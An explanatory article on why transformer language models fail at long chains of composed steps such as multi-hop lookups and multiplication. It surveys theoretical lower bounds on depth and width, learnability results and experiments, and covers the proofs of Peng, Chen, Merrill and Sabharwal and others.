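# Why language models lose accuracy as a task chains more steps

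## What a composed task is and what "impossible" can mean

Large language models are programs that continue a text one small piece at a time, and nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. A composed task requires applying operations in sequence, each to the result of the one before. Long multiplication and tracing a family tree are examples. Models that do a single operation almost perfectly often fail when a task chains many together. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a small optimisation problem, and found that accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew. Newer models get much further before they fail, but researchers still disagree about why they fail. Some have argued, partly by proof, that a transformer of fixed size cannot avoid these failures.

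### One question at several lengths

Suppose every person has an instructor, and Jennifer's is Robert. "Who is the instructor of Jennifer?" takes one lookup. "Who is the instructor of the instructor of Jennifer?" takes two, and the second cannot begin until the first has produced Robert. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) built datasets of such questions for *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, the larger of which has 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as instructor and teacher. They treat each relation r as a function from one person to another, so the answer to a question starting from person e is rₖ(…r₂(r₁(e))…). The chain length, k, is the number of operations that must happen in sequence. Researchers also call each operation a step or a hop.

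Accuracy at length k is the share of questions of that length, kept out of the training data, that the model answers correctly. Yao and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on all the single facts plus 20,000 questions of one length, then tested it on 3,000 unseen questions of the same length. The model had to answer immediately. It scored 99.9% at k = 2, but 2.5% at k = 3 and 2.0% at k = 4, which is no better than guessing.

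Much larger models show a milder form of the same effect. In a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Subramani lengthened a single question hop by hop and put it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out its reasoning. In the shortest version, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and answer with the chemical element that has that atomic number. Astra got this right in all 20 tries. Accuracy falls to 70% when "Belgrade" is replaced with the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, to 62% when "the Danube" is in turn replaced with the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when "Ulm" is replaced with Einstein's birth city. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one question with 20 to 50 tries per version, and the gap between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. Each hop also adds a new fact, which may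 be hard to recall regardless of the question's length. Yao and colleagues avoid that problem by using invented people, but their questions are nothing like what anyone asks a chatbot.

Scoring only the final answer hides where a chain went wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes step accuracy from task accuracy. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which the model does step i correctly, regardless of earlier mistakes. Task accuracy is the share in which it reaches step i without any mistake. If a model makes a mistake at step 3, it fails the task, but step 4 still counts as correct if the model correctly applies the operation to the wrong number from step 3. The paper also defines the horizon length as the chain length at which task accuracy drops below a set level, usually 50%.

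### How a transformer produces an answer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard model described in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), the transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The lists then pass in sequence through L layers, each of which takes in and outputs one list per token. Designers fix L, the model's depth, when they build the model.

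Information moves between tokens through attention. For every position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the list at that position by a matrix of weights (the numbers that training sets). It compares the query at position i with the key at each position j and turns the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one. The output is a weighted average of the values:

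yᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

The condition j ≤ i, called causal masking, means that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, which suits a model that writes from left to right. A layer computes several of these averages in parallel, each in a unit called a head, which has its own matrices. A small network then reworks the list at each position separately. Three numbers describe how much a layer can handle: H heads, d numbers per head and p bits of precision per number. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the product Hdp the width, which is roughly the number of bits that attention can bring to one position in one layer.

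When the prompt contains the facts about instructors, the two-hop question takes two lookups. At the last position, the query formed from "Jennifer" matches the key for the sentence about her, so the weighted average is mostly Robert. The next lookup needs a query formed from "Robert". All the heads in a layer work at once from the same inputs, so that query can't be formed until the next layer. In this simple scheme, each hop takes one layer. More efficient schemes can save some layers because other positions can do lookups at the same time. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the prompt contains only the question and the facts are stored in the weights, but the second lookup still has to come after the first.

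After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the next token. If that token is the answer, it is a single-pass answer, and the model had L layers to compute it whether the question had two hops or twenty. The model can instead write "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" first. Each token it writes becomes input, so the next pass starts at the first layer with Robert's name in the text. Such intermediate tokens form a chain of thought.

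Some recent models are looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers more than once. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs all 22 of its layers twice and so applies 44. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI uses loops in part of GPT-6 Astra. Raschka quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If the designers set the number of loops in advance, the depth is larger but still fixed, and L should count every application of a layer. In other designs, the number of loops, and therefore the depth, varies from token to token, usually up to a maximum.

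### Chains that branch

Most composed tasks are not a single line of lookups. Dziri and colleagues describe them with a computation graph, in which every value that a procedure produces is a node and arrows run from the values that go into an operation to the value that comes out. Their worked example is 7 × 49 by the schoolbook method:

| Stage | What happens | New values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the digits | 7, 4, 9 |
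| 1 | Multiply 7 × 4 and 7 × 9 | 28, 63 |
| 2 | Split each product into tens and units | 2, 8, 6, 3 |
| 3 | Add 8 + 6 | 14 |
| 4 | Split 14 | 1, 4 |
| 5 | Add 2 + 1 | 3 |
| 6 | Join the digits 3, 4, 3 | 343 |

The graph has 14 nodes, 11 of which are results of operations. Its depth, the longest path from an input to the answer, is 6. This is the task's chain length, because the other five operations can be done in parallel with those six. Width is meant to capture how many values a solver must hold at once. Dziri and colleagues base it on the most common distance of nodes from the inputs, which here is two, with four nodes at that distance. For the instructor questions, the graph is a single line of depth k.

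A graph like this describes one procedure for solving a problem, and another procedure may have a shallower graph. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats the addition of two n-digit numbers as a chain of n carries and concludes that a transformer with fewer than n layers cannot do it exactly in one pass. That conclusion holds only for the schoolbook procedure. A carry reaches a given column if some column to its right produces one and every column in between would pass it along. A circuit can check this for all the columns at once, in a few stages however long the numbers are, provided its gates accept many inputs. An arbitrary lookup table has no such regularity to exploit, so it is a better subject for an impossibility proof.

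### Cannot compute, cannot learn, does not carry out

When a model fails at k = 4, people say it "can't" do four hops, but "can't" may mean any of three things.

One meaning of "impossible" concerns expressibility, where no setting of the weights makes a transformer of a given size compute the task. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) use the word in this sense in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, and they state the limits of their results. Their proof about combining two functions (for example, to find the birthday of Chopin's father) covers only a single attention layer, and only when the number of possible inputs to each function is large compared with the layer's width. Even then, it guarantees some wrong answers but does not rule out that most are right. Their separate result for any fixed number of layers depends on a conjecture that was unproven when they wrote,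 and it applies only to problems above some unknown size.

Learnability is a separate question, because suitable weights may exist even if training doesn't find them with a reasonable amount of data and compute. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, a network scored 2.0% after training on 20,000 four-hop questions and 6.3% after training on a million. The same network scored 100% with two million, an eighth of all the four-hop questions possible in the small world they tested. Weights that solve the task therefore existed all along, and a limit on what the network could express did not cause the 2.0% score.

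Large commercial models show a similar pattern. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues note that all the tasks on which their models broke down belong to a class that transformers can express. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models, including GPT-4o, that received extra training on invented facts. Without a chain of thought, these models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was an ordinary fact about the world. Both kinds of question have two hops, so a shortage of layers alone is a poor explanation for the failure.

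Theorists also recognize that transformers can express more than they learn. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves results about what transformers can express, but acknowledges that one result still overestimates what they learn. With a long enough chain of thought, a transformer can in principle run any algorithm, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) proves that much less can be learned in a way that carries over to longer inputs. With a finite vocabulary and standard position encodings, what can be learned this way lies within TC0, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using majority-vote gates.

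The remaining possibility is that the model has the procedure but executes it unreliably. Similarly, a person who makes one mistake while adding a thousand figures still knows how to add. Sinha and colleagues distinguish execution from planning, which is deciding what steps to take, and from knowing how to do each step. To test execution alone, they give the model both the plan and the knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each word a number, and the model is given the words to look up, so it only has to keep a running total.

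Accuracy alone doesn't show why a model fails at a composed task, and the remedy depends on the reason. If no setting of the model's weights can do the task, more training data won't help, but extra layers or a chain of thought might. If such weights exist but training doesn't find them, more or better examples should help. If the model has learned every step but sometimes gets one wrong, its accuracy depends on how often that happens and whether the errors are caught.

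Researchers have offered four main accounts of the failure. Peng and colleagues and the survey by Yuan and colleagues defend the limited-depth account, a claim about expressibility, which says that long chains need more sequential stages than a fixed stack of layers can supply. The compounding-errors account is about execution, and it holds whatever causes the errors. If each step succeeds with probability p and nothing repairs a mistake, then k steps succeed with probability pᵏ, so 99% accuracy per step leaves about a 37% chance of success after a hundred steps. Sinha and colleagues trace such assumptions to the AI researcher Yann LeCun in 2023, and Dziri and colleagues proved more careful versions of the argument. Dziri and colleagues are also the main source of the shallow-learning account, which concerns learnability. It says that training teaches a model to match fragments of worked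 problems it has seen, and that long chains contain unfamiliar fragments. Sinha and colleagues favour a fourth account, slips in execution. They agree with LeCun that single steps go wrong, but they measured an error rate that changes along the chain, and they found that larger models, and models that write out their reasoning, keep going for much longer.

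## The case that too few layers cannot compose functions

The clearest proof of the limited-depth account is for a model with a single layer. Peng and colleagues put two lists of facts in the prompt. One gives everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen"), the other gives everyone's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), and the question is what John's mother does for a living. If the first list is the function g, the second is f, and John is x, the answer is f(g(x)). The number of possible inputs to each function, n, is called the domain size.

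Their theorem is that one attention layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

H(d+1)p < n log n

where the left-hand side is almost exactly the layer's width, Hdp, and the logarithm is to base two. A result of this kind is a lower bound, a proof that some resource (here the width of the layer) cannot fall below a stated amount. It is also unconditional, which means that it doesn't rest on any unproven conjecture.

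### Three people and one short message

The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute an answer when each holds part of the input. Faye knows f, Grace knows g and Xavier knows x. Faye and Grace may each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Only the length of Faye's message is limited. Grace's message can be any length, all three can compute for as long as they like, and Faye and Grace may even know x.

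Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Xavier now needs Helen's profession, which only Faye knows. But Faye doesn't know the question is about Helen, because Grace can't tell her. Faye's message has to work whoever John's mother is, so she has to send her whole list of professions. There are nⁿ possible lists, so it takes n log n bits to tell them apart.

With four people and four professions, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible lists, which need 8 bits. If Faye sends only 7 bits, she has 128 different messages for 256 lists, so at least two lists lead to the same message. Those two lists give different professions for at least one person. If that person is John's mother, Xavier has the same information in both cases and gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

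The remaining step is to show that an attention layer amounts to a conversation of this kind. At position t, where the answer has to appear, one head computes

yₜ = Σ rⱼvⱼ / Σ rⱼ

where vⱼ is the value at position j and rⱼ is the exponential of the match between the query at t and the key at j. (Dividing exponentials by their total in this way is called softmax.) Both sums run over every token in the prompt, and each token belongs to Faye's list, Grace's list or Xavier's question. So the formula splits:

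yₜ = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

Faye can compute F and F′ from her own tokens and the query. F is a list of d numbers and F′ is a single number, so she sends (d+1)p bits for each head and H(d+1)p bits for the layer. Grace does the same with G and G′. Xavier adds everything up, divides, and applies the network that follows the attention step, which the proof allows to be arbitrarily powerful. If the layer could compose any two functions, Faye would have told Xavier enough about f in H(d+1)p bits, which is impossible when that is fewer than the n log n bits f needs.

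This argument works only for the first layer. By the second layer, the query at the final position may already contain "Helen", so Xavier would have to tell Faye that name before she could compute her sums. That extra round makes the task easy, since Xavier can send one name and Faye can send back one profession, using about log n bits each way.

### What the bound comes to in numbers

For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, roughly the shape of a layer in OpenAI's GPT-3, H(d+1)p is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The quantity n log n passes this at about n = 14,350. Two lists of that length, written out as sentences, would fill somewhat under 200,000 tokens. That is a long prompt, but some current models accept longer ones.

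Above that threshold the layer must get some questions wrong. Peng and colleagues show that if the functions are random, the probability of a wrong answer is at least R/(3n log n), where R = n log n − H(d+1)p is the number of bits by which Faye's message falls short.

This formula undersells the result, since it can never exceed one third, however large n is. The inequality from which they derive it yields more. Averaged over the n people, Faye's message carries at most log n − R/n bits about any one person's profession, so R/n bits are missing. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns missing information into errors. If δ is the probability of a wrong answer and h(δ) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the answer is wrong, then

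h(δ) + δ log n ≥ R/n

Since h(δ) is never more than 1, δ must be at least (R/n − 1)/log n. For the layer above, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Domain size n | Error of at least, by R/(3n log n) | Error of at least, by the sharper form |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10% | 24% |
| 30,000 | 18.5% | 49% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 82% |

The sharper figures cannot be improved much. If Faye spells out as many professions as fit in her message and leaves out the rest, the error rate at n = 30,000 is about 56%, so the best possible message fails between 49% and 56% of the time. An actual layer probably does worse. As Peng and colleagues point out, the proof lets the parties use any encoding, while a real attention head can send only a weighted sum, which is a poor way to pack thousands of values that must each be recoverable.

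These numbers assume that f is random, which matters a lot in practice. Real lists are more predictable, and for them the information content of f replaces n log n. If there are only 50 professions, all equally common, each person's profession takes 5.6 bits to specify instead of about 14, and the threshold for the same layer rises from 14,350 people to about 35,000.

The theorem's other assumption is that f is in the prompt. If the model learned everyone's profession in training, the network after the attention step can already contain f, so attention doesn't have to pass along any information about f. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the questions about instructors from Yao and colleagues, or to Subramani's question about Belgrade's airport.

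### One layer can't always look up a single fact

Grace hardly matters in this proof, because her message doesn't count toward the communication limit. Peng and colleagues conclude in a remark that evaluating f is the step the layer can't do. The same reasoning applies to a prompt that lists the birthplaces of many famous people and ends with "where was Einstein born?", provided the answer has to appear at the last token.

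One attention layer is supposed to be good at a single lookup, but it can fail here because of where the name appears in the prompt. The last token is the question mark, and its query in the first layer depends on that token alone, so the query is the same whether the question is about Einstein or Curie. The layer therefore has to return a summary of everybody's birthplace. Einstein's name arrives as part of the same average, too late to affect which birthplace the layer retrieves.

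In the first version of their paper, from February 2024, Peng and colleagues read the answer at the token "John". In the version published at the conference COLM later that year, they read it at the question mark or an end-of-text marker. Composition is impossible either way, because nothing at John's position in the first layer indicates that his mother is Helen. Lookup is impossible only when the answer is read at a token other than the name.

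Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, reduce this to its simplest form, where the model is given a row of n bits and a number i and must output the i-th bit. If i comes last, one small layer can do this, and its size needn't grow with n. They represent position k as the point on a circle at angle k, and the number i as the point at angle i. The two points match best when k = i, so attention can pick out the right bit. If i comes first, the size of a single layer must grow at least as fast as some power of n. Two small layers are enough in that case, because the first can copy i to every position.

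They also trained small models on rows of 8 to 64 bits. One-layer transformers learned the task in all 20 runs when the index came last and in none of 20 when it came first, even with only 8 bits. Two-layer transformers learned it in 39 of 40 runs with the index first. These results fit the theory, although Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia warn that a failure to learn isn't evidence of impossibility.

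Ordinary text adds another obstacle because it puts a name and its birthplace in separate tokens, as in "Einstein: Ulm". Even if the question ends with "Einstein", so that attention can find the earlier "Einstein" directly, it retrieves only "Einstein", because the birthplace is stored in the next position. Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*. If the name and birthplace share a position, one head with four numbers per position can do the lookup, with a precision that grows only as the logarithm of n, the number of names. If they are in neighbouring positions, Hampe and colleagues prove that the width of a single layer has to grow in proportion to n log n. Two small layers again suffice, since the first can copy each token into the position after it.

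So the theorem is less specific to composition than its title suggests. One layer can combine pieces of information only once, which rules out many simple tasks besides composition. Two layers are enough to compose two functions when each token holds one entry of a function, and large language models have dozens of layers.

Peng and colleagues nevertheless call function composition "an inherent weakness of the Transformer architecture" in their introduction. The proof doesn't support this for any model that people use. They suspect that the weakness carries over to multiple layers, but their evidence is a handful of examples in which chatbots failed to compose functions with domains far smaller than the proof requires. Those failures count against the theorem as an explanation, because a model that goes wrong with a few dozen facts in its prompt is far from exceeding even a single layer's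 capacity in bits.

### More precise numbers don't rescue a single layer

The proof counts bits, so a single head could meet its bound by using a number with enough digits to hold the entire list f. Kozachinskiy (2024) showed in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* that this workaround fails for function composition. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) developed the method further in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*.

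Both papers replace the counting of bits with the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of yes-or-no functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the question is whether John's mother is a doctor, the input is the mother's identity, and each possible list of professions defines one function in the family. Every pattern of yes and no across the n possible mothers comes from some list, so the VC dimension is at least n. A small layer can't reach that dimension because it only combines a few numbers computed from one part of the prompt with a few computed from the other, using a limited number of arithmetic operations. A known theorem caps the VC dimension of any such calculation, even when the numbers have infinitely many digits.

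Peng and colleagues put no limit on the size of the network after the attention step. This theorem allows infinite precision, so it has to take that size into account, since a big enough network could unpack the whole prompt from a single infinitely long number and then compute anything. It shows that the number of heads, the numbers per head or the size of that network must grow at least as fast as some power of n. The theorem doesn't specify the power, so it has no counterpart to the figure of 14,350.

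The 2025 paper by Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proposes Strassen attention, which lets one layer of constant size compose two functions. Ordinary attention gives a weight to each token. Strassen attention gives a weight to each pair of tokens, so a single term of the average can join "the mother of John is Helen" with "Helen is a doctor". That term belongs to neither Faye nor Grace, so the sum no longer splits into one part for each person. For a prompt of N tokens, the computation in Strassen attention grows faster than the N² of ordinary attention but more slowly than the N³ of earlier three-way mechanisms.

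Another option is to combine attention with recurrent layers, which read the text one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves a lower bound for composing two functions in such a hybrid, but the bound grows only as the square root of n, compared with n log n for an attention layer alone. It is an open question whether the hybrid needs that much less or the proof is just weaker.

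### The first proof for several layers

Until late 2024, every proof of this kind for models with more than one layer, including the one by Peng and colleagues, relied on a conjecture. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional bound. It holds for any fixed number of layers in decoders, the transformers with causal masking that nearly all chatbots use.

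They needed a harder task than plain composition because a model with several layers can do two lookups in the time of one. Suppose the list of professions comes before the list of mothers. While the final position is still searching for John, the position that holds "the mother of John is Helen" can look up Helen's profession. When the final position gets to John's entry, "doctor" is already there.

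To prevent this, Chen, Peng and Wu give every function after the first a second argument. Starting from a value i₀, the model has to compute

i₁ = f₁(i₀), i₂ = f₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1))

and all the w's appear together in the last token of the prompt. It's as if the question were what John's mother did in 1987, with the list giving a profession for every person in every year and the year revealed only at the very end. The position about John's mother can't look up her profession in advance, because it doesn't know which year to use, and there are too many years to store all the answers. The prompt also lists the functions in reverse, with the last one to be applied coming first. Causal masking then keeps the positions that hold f_L from drawing on anything about the earlier steps.

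The conversation now has one player for each piece of the prompt, in text order, and one round for each layer. In each round, every player tells all the earlier players everything they know. The earlier players reply with at most 2Hdp bits for each token the asking player holds. The asking player keeps the replies, but the players who replied forget what they were told, because causal masking lets information move only from earlier text to later text. After L rounds, the player with the last token must answer. Chen and colleagues call this the autoregressive communication model, and they split the softmax sums in the same way to show that any L-layer decoder fits into it.

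The proof repeats the argument about Faye's lists once per layer. After the first round, a great many versions of the later functions would have led to the same replies, so the players nearer the end of the text can't tell these versions apart. Chen and colleagues fix a large set of such versions before the next round. Players who can't distinguish two versions of a function then ask the same thing whichever version is real. The players who hold the remaining functions keep no lasting record of which version is real, so their replies don't depend on it. Each round therefore reveals only a little, and a large set of indistinguishable versions remains.

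After L rounds, many versions of f_L are still possible. The proof also tracks how many values i_(L−1) can take, to ensure that the chain can still reach many entries of f_L. If both numbers are large enough, two of the remaining versions must differ at an entry the chain can reach. The last player receives the same messages in both cases and so gives the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of the two versions.

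The theorem is that an L-layer decoder can't solve this task with L functions if

Hdp ≤ N^(2^(−4L))

where N is the number of tokens in the prompt. One more layer changes everything. With L + 1 layers, a single head per layer is enough, and the numbers per head and the precision need to grow only as powers of log N. The first layer fetches i₀ and brings it to the last token, and each later layer does one lookup. For L = 1, this is the problem about Einstein again: one layer fails because the starting value isn't in the last token, and two layers succeed.

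### How far the bound for several layers reaches

The exponent 2^(−4L) falls from 1/16 for one layer to 1/256 for two and 1/4,096 for three. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side is 1,000,000^(1/256), or about 1.06. Only a layer with one head, one number and one bit could be that small, but Chen and colleagues follow the usual assumption that numbers have at least log N bits, which is 20 here. So the theorem doesn't apply to any two-layer model with a million tokens, and each further layer makes the right-hand side even smaller.

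For the layer described earlier, Hdp is 196,608. Two such layers meet the theorem's stated condition only if the prompt is longer than about 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens. Using the exact list sizes from the proof reduces the required length, but it is still over 10⁷⁰⁰ tokens, far longer than any real prompt. The theorem also covers depths only up to roughly log log N, which is about 4 for a million tokens.

Chen and colleagues write that the theorem provides a theoretical justification for the failures that Dziri and colleagues found in multiplication and logic puzzles. It's hard to agree, because those problems take up a tiny fraction of even an ordinary prompt, and the models that failed on them had many layers. The theorem does show that for any fixed number of layers, there is a composed task that no fixed width can handle at every prompt length, while one extra layer makes it easy. The proof doesn't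 settle whether this ever matters for a model that someone might build.

However, the true threshold may be far lower than the proven one. With one layer and a million tokens, the formula of Chen and colleagues covers widths only up to about 2.4. The argument about Faye and Xavier covers widths up to roughly 9 million bits, if the prompt consists of two lists of 500,000 one-token entries. Since the method for several layers gives a far weaker bound than the one already known for one layer, it would be surprising if its bound were close to the true threshold for two or three layers.

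Progress on this has been slow. In July 2026, Kozachinskiy and colleagues still cited Chen and colleagues for what is known about several layers, and listed as open whether any such bound holds for numbers of unlimited precision. Yao and colleagues pointed out another gap. The proof needs functions with two arguments, so it doesn't cover a plain chain of lookups, such as the instructor of the instructor of Jennifer, where working ahead does save layers.

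Composing relations may be a better example of a task that several layers can't do. Kozachinskiy and colleagues introduced this task in the paper on Strassen attention. One instance is deciding whether any friend of John's is a colleague of Mary's. John has many friends, so the model can't look up a single intermediate name and has to compare all his friends with all Mary's colleagues. They proved that one small standard layer can't do this, but only conjectured that no constant number of small layers can.

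For some other designs, the bounds are already stronger than for transformers. In *Indexing*, Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no fixed number of small recurrent layers can pick out the i-th bit when i comes last, even with infinite precision. The same is true of state-space models such as Mamba and of causally masked linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute. All of these must compress the earlier text into a memory of limited size before i specifies which bit is needed. A standard transformer avoids this problem by keeping the values for every earlier token. In the paper's experiments, none of the other designs learned the task at 64 bits with up to four layers.

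### Models that read in both directions

Chen and colleagues' proof depends on causal masking, and without it their task becomes much easier. In an encoder, such as Google's BERT, every position draws on the whole text, including what comes later. The first layer of an encoder can therefore copy the w's from the last token to every position, and after that the model can work on later steps before it has finished earlier ones. In the next layer, each position looks up the step that follows its own. In the layer after that, it looks up the result of the position it has just found, which already covers two steps. The number of steps covered doubles with every layer, and 2 log L + 1 layers are enough for L functions.

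With 64 functions, that's 13 layers for a small encoder, while a small decoder needs 65 once the prompt is long enough for the theorem to apply. This was the first proof that didn't rely on unproven conjectures to show that encoders have such an advantage on some tasks. The advantage depends largely on word order, because the decoder learns the question only after reading all the facts. If the prompt began with the w's and then listed the functions in the same order as before, every position in a decoder could also draw on the w's, and the decoder could use the same doubling trick.

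Proving a similar lower bound for encoders would be much harder. Chen and colleagues show that an encoder can imitate a circuit built from symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. For a circuit three gates deep, the encoder has 18 layers. So a proof that 18-layer encoders need a width of at least some fixed power of N for a given task would also prove that three-deep circuits need more than a linear number of wires for it. Complexity theorists had not proved a bound that strong when Chen and colleagues wrote, despite decades of work on such circuits.

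## The case that depth must grow with the chain

The bounds from communication complexity only rule something out when the lists of facts or the prompt are enormous. A different argument works even when each list has five entries, as long as the chain is long enough. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved its main step, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer in a single pass only problems in TC0, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve.

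### Why single-pass answers lie in TC0

A circuit here is a network of gates that each take in bits and output one bit. A gate in TC0 can have any number of inputs, and it outputs 1 when at least (or at most) a certain number of them are 1. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for every input length N, with the number of gates growing no faster than some power of N.

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each list of numbers inside the transformer takes up c log N bits, for some constant c. That is enough to identify any position in the prompt but far too little to hold the whole prompt. A function of c log N bits has only N^c possible inputs, so a circuit can contain its complete table, with one gate for each input. The circuit therefore needs only three levels of gates to compute whatever happens at a single position, however complicated the function is, and it can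 do this for all positions at once.

Only attention has to combine more than that, because it adds up N terms. Threshold gates can do this (with rounding) in some constant number of levels, s. Each layer needs two such sums, one for the total of the weights and one for the weighted average, plus three tables. The first compares queries with keys, the second scales the values, and the third replaces the small network at the end of the layer. With one more table to read in the tokens, L layers become a circuit with

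3 + (9 + 2s)L

levels. For 96 layers that's a large number, but it stays the same however long the prompt or the chain gets.

Merrill and Sabharwal attribute this limit to the way transformers process all positions in parallel, which is also what makes them practical to train. They suspect that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit. The proof covers only a single pass. It doesn't apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, because doing so adds serial computation.

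### Following five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and k instructions rearrange them in turn. The task is to find where the cup that starts leftmost ends up. Each instruction is a function from five places to five places, so this is a composed task with domain size n = 5. The argument about Faye's message doesn't help here, because she could describe a whole instruction in 12 bits.

Complexity theorists nevertheless believe that no constant-depth circuit can solve this for every k. Their reason is a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s, which shows that sequences of shuffles can compute logical operations. For example, we can compute AND with two suitably chosen shuffles, A and B, that each move all five cups around in a cycle. Each shuffle stands for an input and is replaced with "do nothing" if that input is false. We do A, then B, then undo A, then undo B. If A is "do nothing",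 B and its reversal cancel and the cups end up where they began. The same happens if B is "do nothing". If both are real shuffles, the cups end up in a new cycle.

Since the outcome is again a cycle of five, it can play the part of A or B in a longer sequence. In this way, a logical formula with D levels turns into at most 4^D shuffles. The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with two-input gates, and for those, 4^D is only a power of N. Anyone who can follow the cups can therefore solve every problem in NC1. (With four cups the trick breaks down, because sequences nested deeply enough always cancel, and that version of the problem does lie in TC0.)

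Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. If constant-depth circuits could follow five cups for every k, the two classes would be identical, but most complexity theorists believe they differ. If TC0 ≠ NC1, every transformer with a fixed number of layers must fail on the cups at some length. The argument doesn't determine that length.

### Reachability and logarithmic memory

Peng and colleagues reach a related conclusion by counting memory instead of depth. A program can compute one layer's output at one position by looping over the tokens with a few counters and a running sum, each of which takes a number of bits proportional to log N. The second layer needs the outputs of the first, which are too many to store, so the program recomputes each one whenever it needs it. Further layers are handled the same way. This is slow, but for any fixed number of layers the memory stays proportional to log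 N. The problems that a program can solve in that little memory form the class L.

Their Theorem 3 lists four main tasks that probably need more:

- Reachability, which they call derivability: given a set of partial solutions and the legal steps between them, is there a route from a starting point to a goal?
- 2-SAT: can a set of conditions of the form "this or that" all hold at once?
- Horn-SAT: the same question for if-then rules, such as "if a and b, then c".
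- Circuit evaluation: given a circuit and its inputs, what does it output?

Reachability and 2-SAT are among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems a program can solve in logarithmic memory if it may guess and only one sequence of guesses has to succeed. A fixed-depth transformer can solve them only if NL equals L, the class solvable in logarithmic memory without guessing. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two classes are equal. The other two problems are harder still. A fixed-depth transformer could solve them only if L contained every problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm.

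Peng and colleagues think this largely explains the failures in *Faith and Fate*, since multiplying two numbers amounts to evaluating an arithmetic circuit. But the theorem is about circuits that the prompt spells out and that can be different every time. Multiplication uses the same circuit for all numbers of a given length, and it lies in TC0, so it may be an easy special case even though the general problem is hard.

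A plain chain of lookups is also an easy case. Jennifer has only one instructor, so there are no routes to choose between. A program only has to remember the current person and the number of hops left, which fits in logarithmic memory, so assuming L ≠ NL doesn't show that the task is hard. The argument that long lookup chains need more depth has to rely on the five cups instead.

### Doubling the distance with every layer

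None of this shows how many layers a chain of a given length needs. The simplest scheme uses one layer per hop, but Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that some chains need far fewer.

Their task, k-hop induction heads, chains k lookups within a string. Each hop goes from a token to its most recent earlier occurrence, then one place to the right. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is an a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop leads to that b. The most recent b before that one is followed by c, so two hops lead to c.

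For k = 8, the construction takes five layers:

| Layer | What happens at every position | Hops covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy the token just before this one | 0 |
| 2 | Find the latest earlier position whose copied token matches this position's own token, and store its location as a pointer | 1 |
| 3 | Go to the stored location and copy the pointer found there | 2 |
| 4 | Do the same with the new pointer | 4 |
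| 5 | Do the same again, and read off the token at that location | 8 |

This is the same doubling trick that encoders can use on the task from Chen, Peng and Wu. A decoder can use it here because every hop leads to earlier text. Nearly all the work is wasted, because the model follows a chain from every token to answer a question about one. But the trick needs no extra layers, and a single head with a constant number of values per position is enough.

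Sanford and colleagues give the number of layers for k hops as ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2, with the logarithm rounded down. That's right when k is a power of two, but for other values of k it seems the logarithm should be rounded up. Their formula gives three layers for three hops, but after three layers the pointers in the construction reach only two hops back, so the construction needs a fourth layer.

Their experiments also fit the rounded-up version. They trained small transformers with two to six layers on random strings of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, for every number of hops k up to 16. The two-layer model handled one hop but got at least 10% wrong on anything longer. With three layers, the error was below 1% for one and two hops and then rose quickly. Four layers did well up to four hops, five up to eight and six up to 16. If rounding down were correct, four layers should have been enough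 for seven hops.

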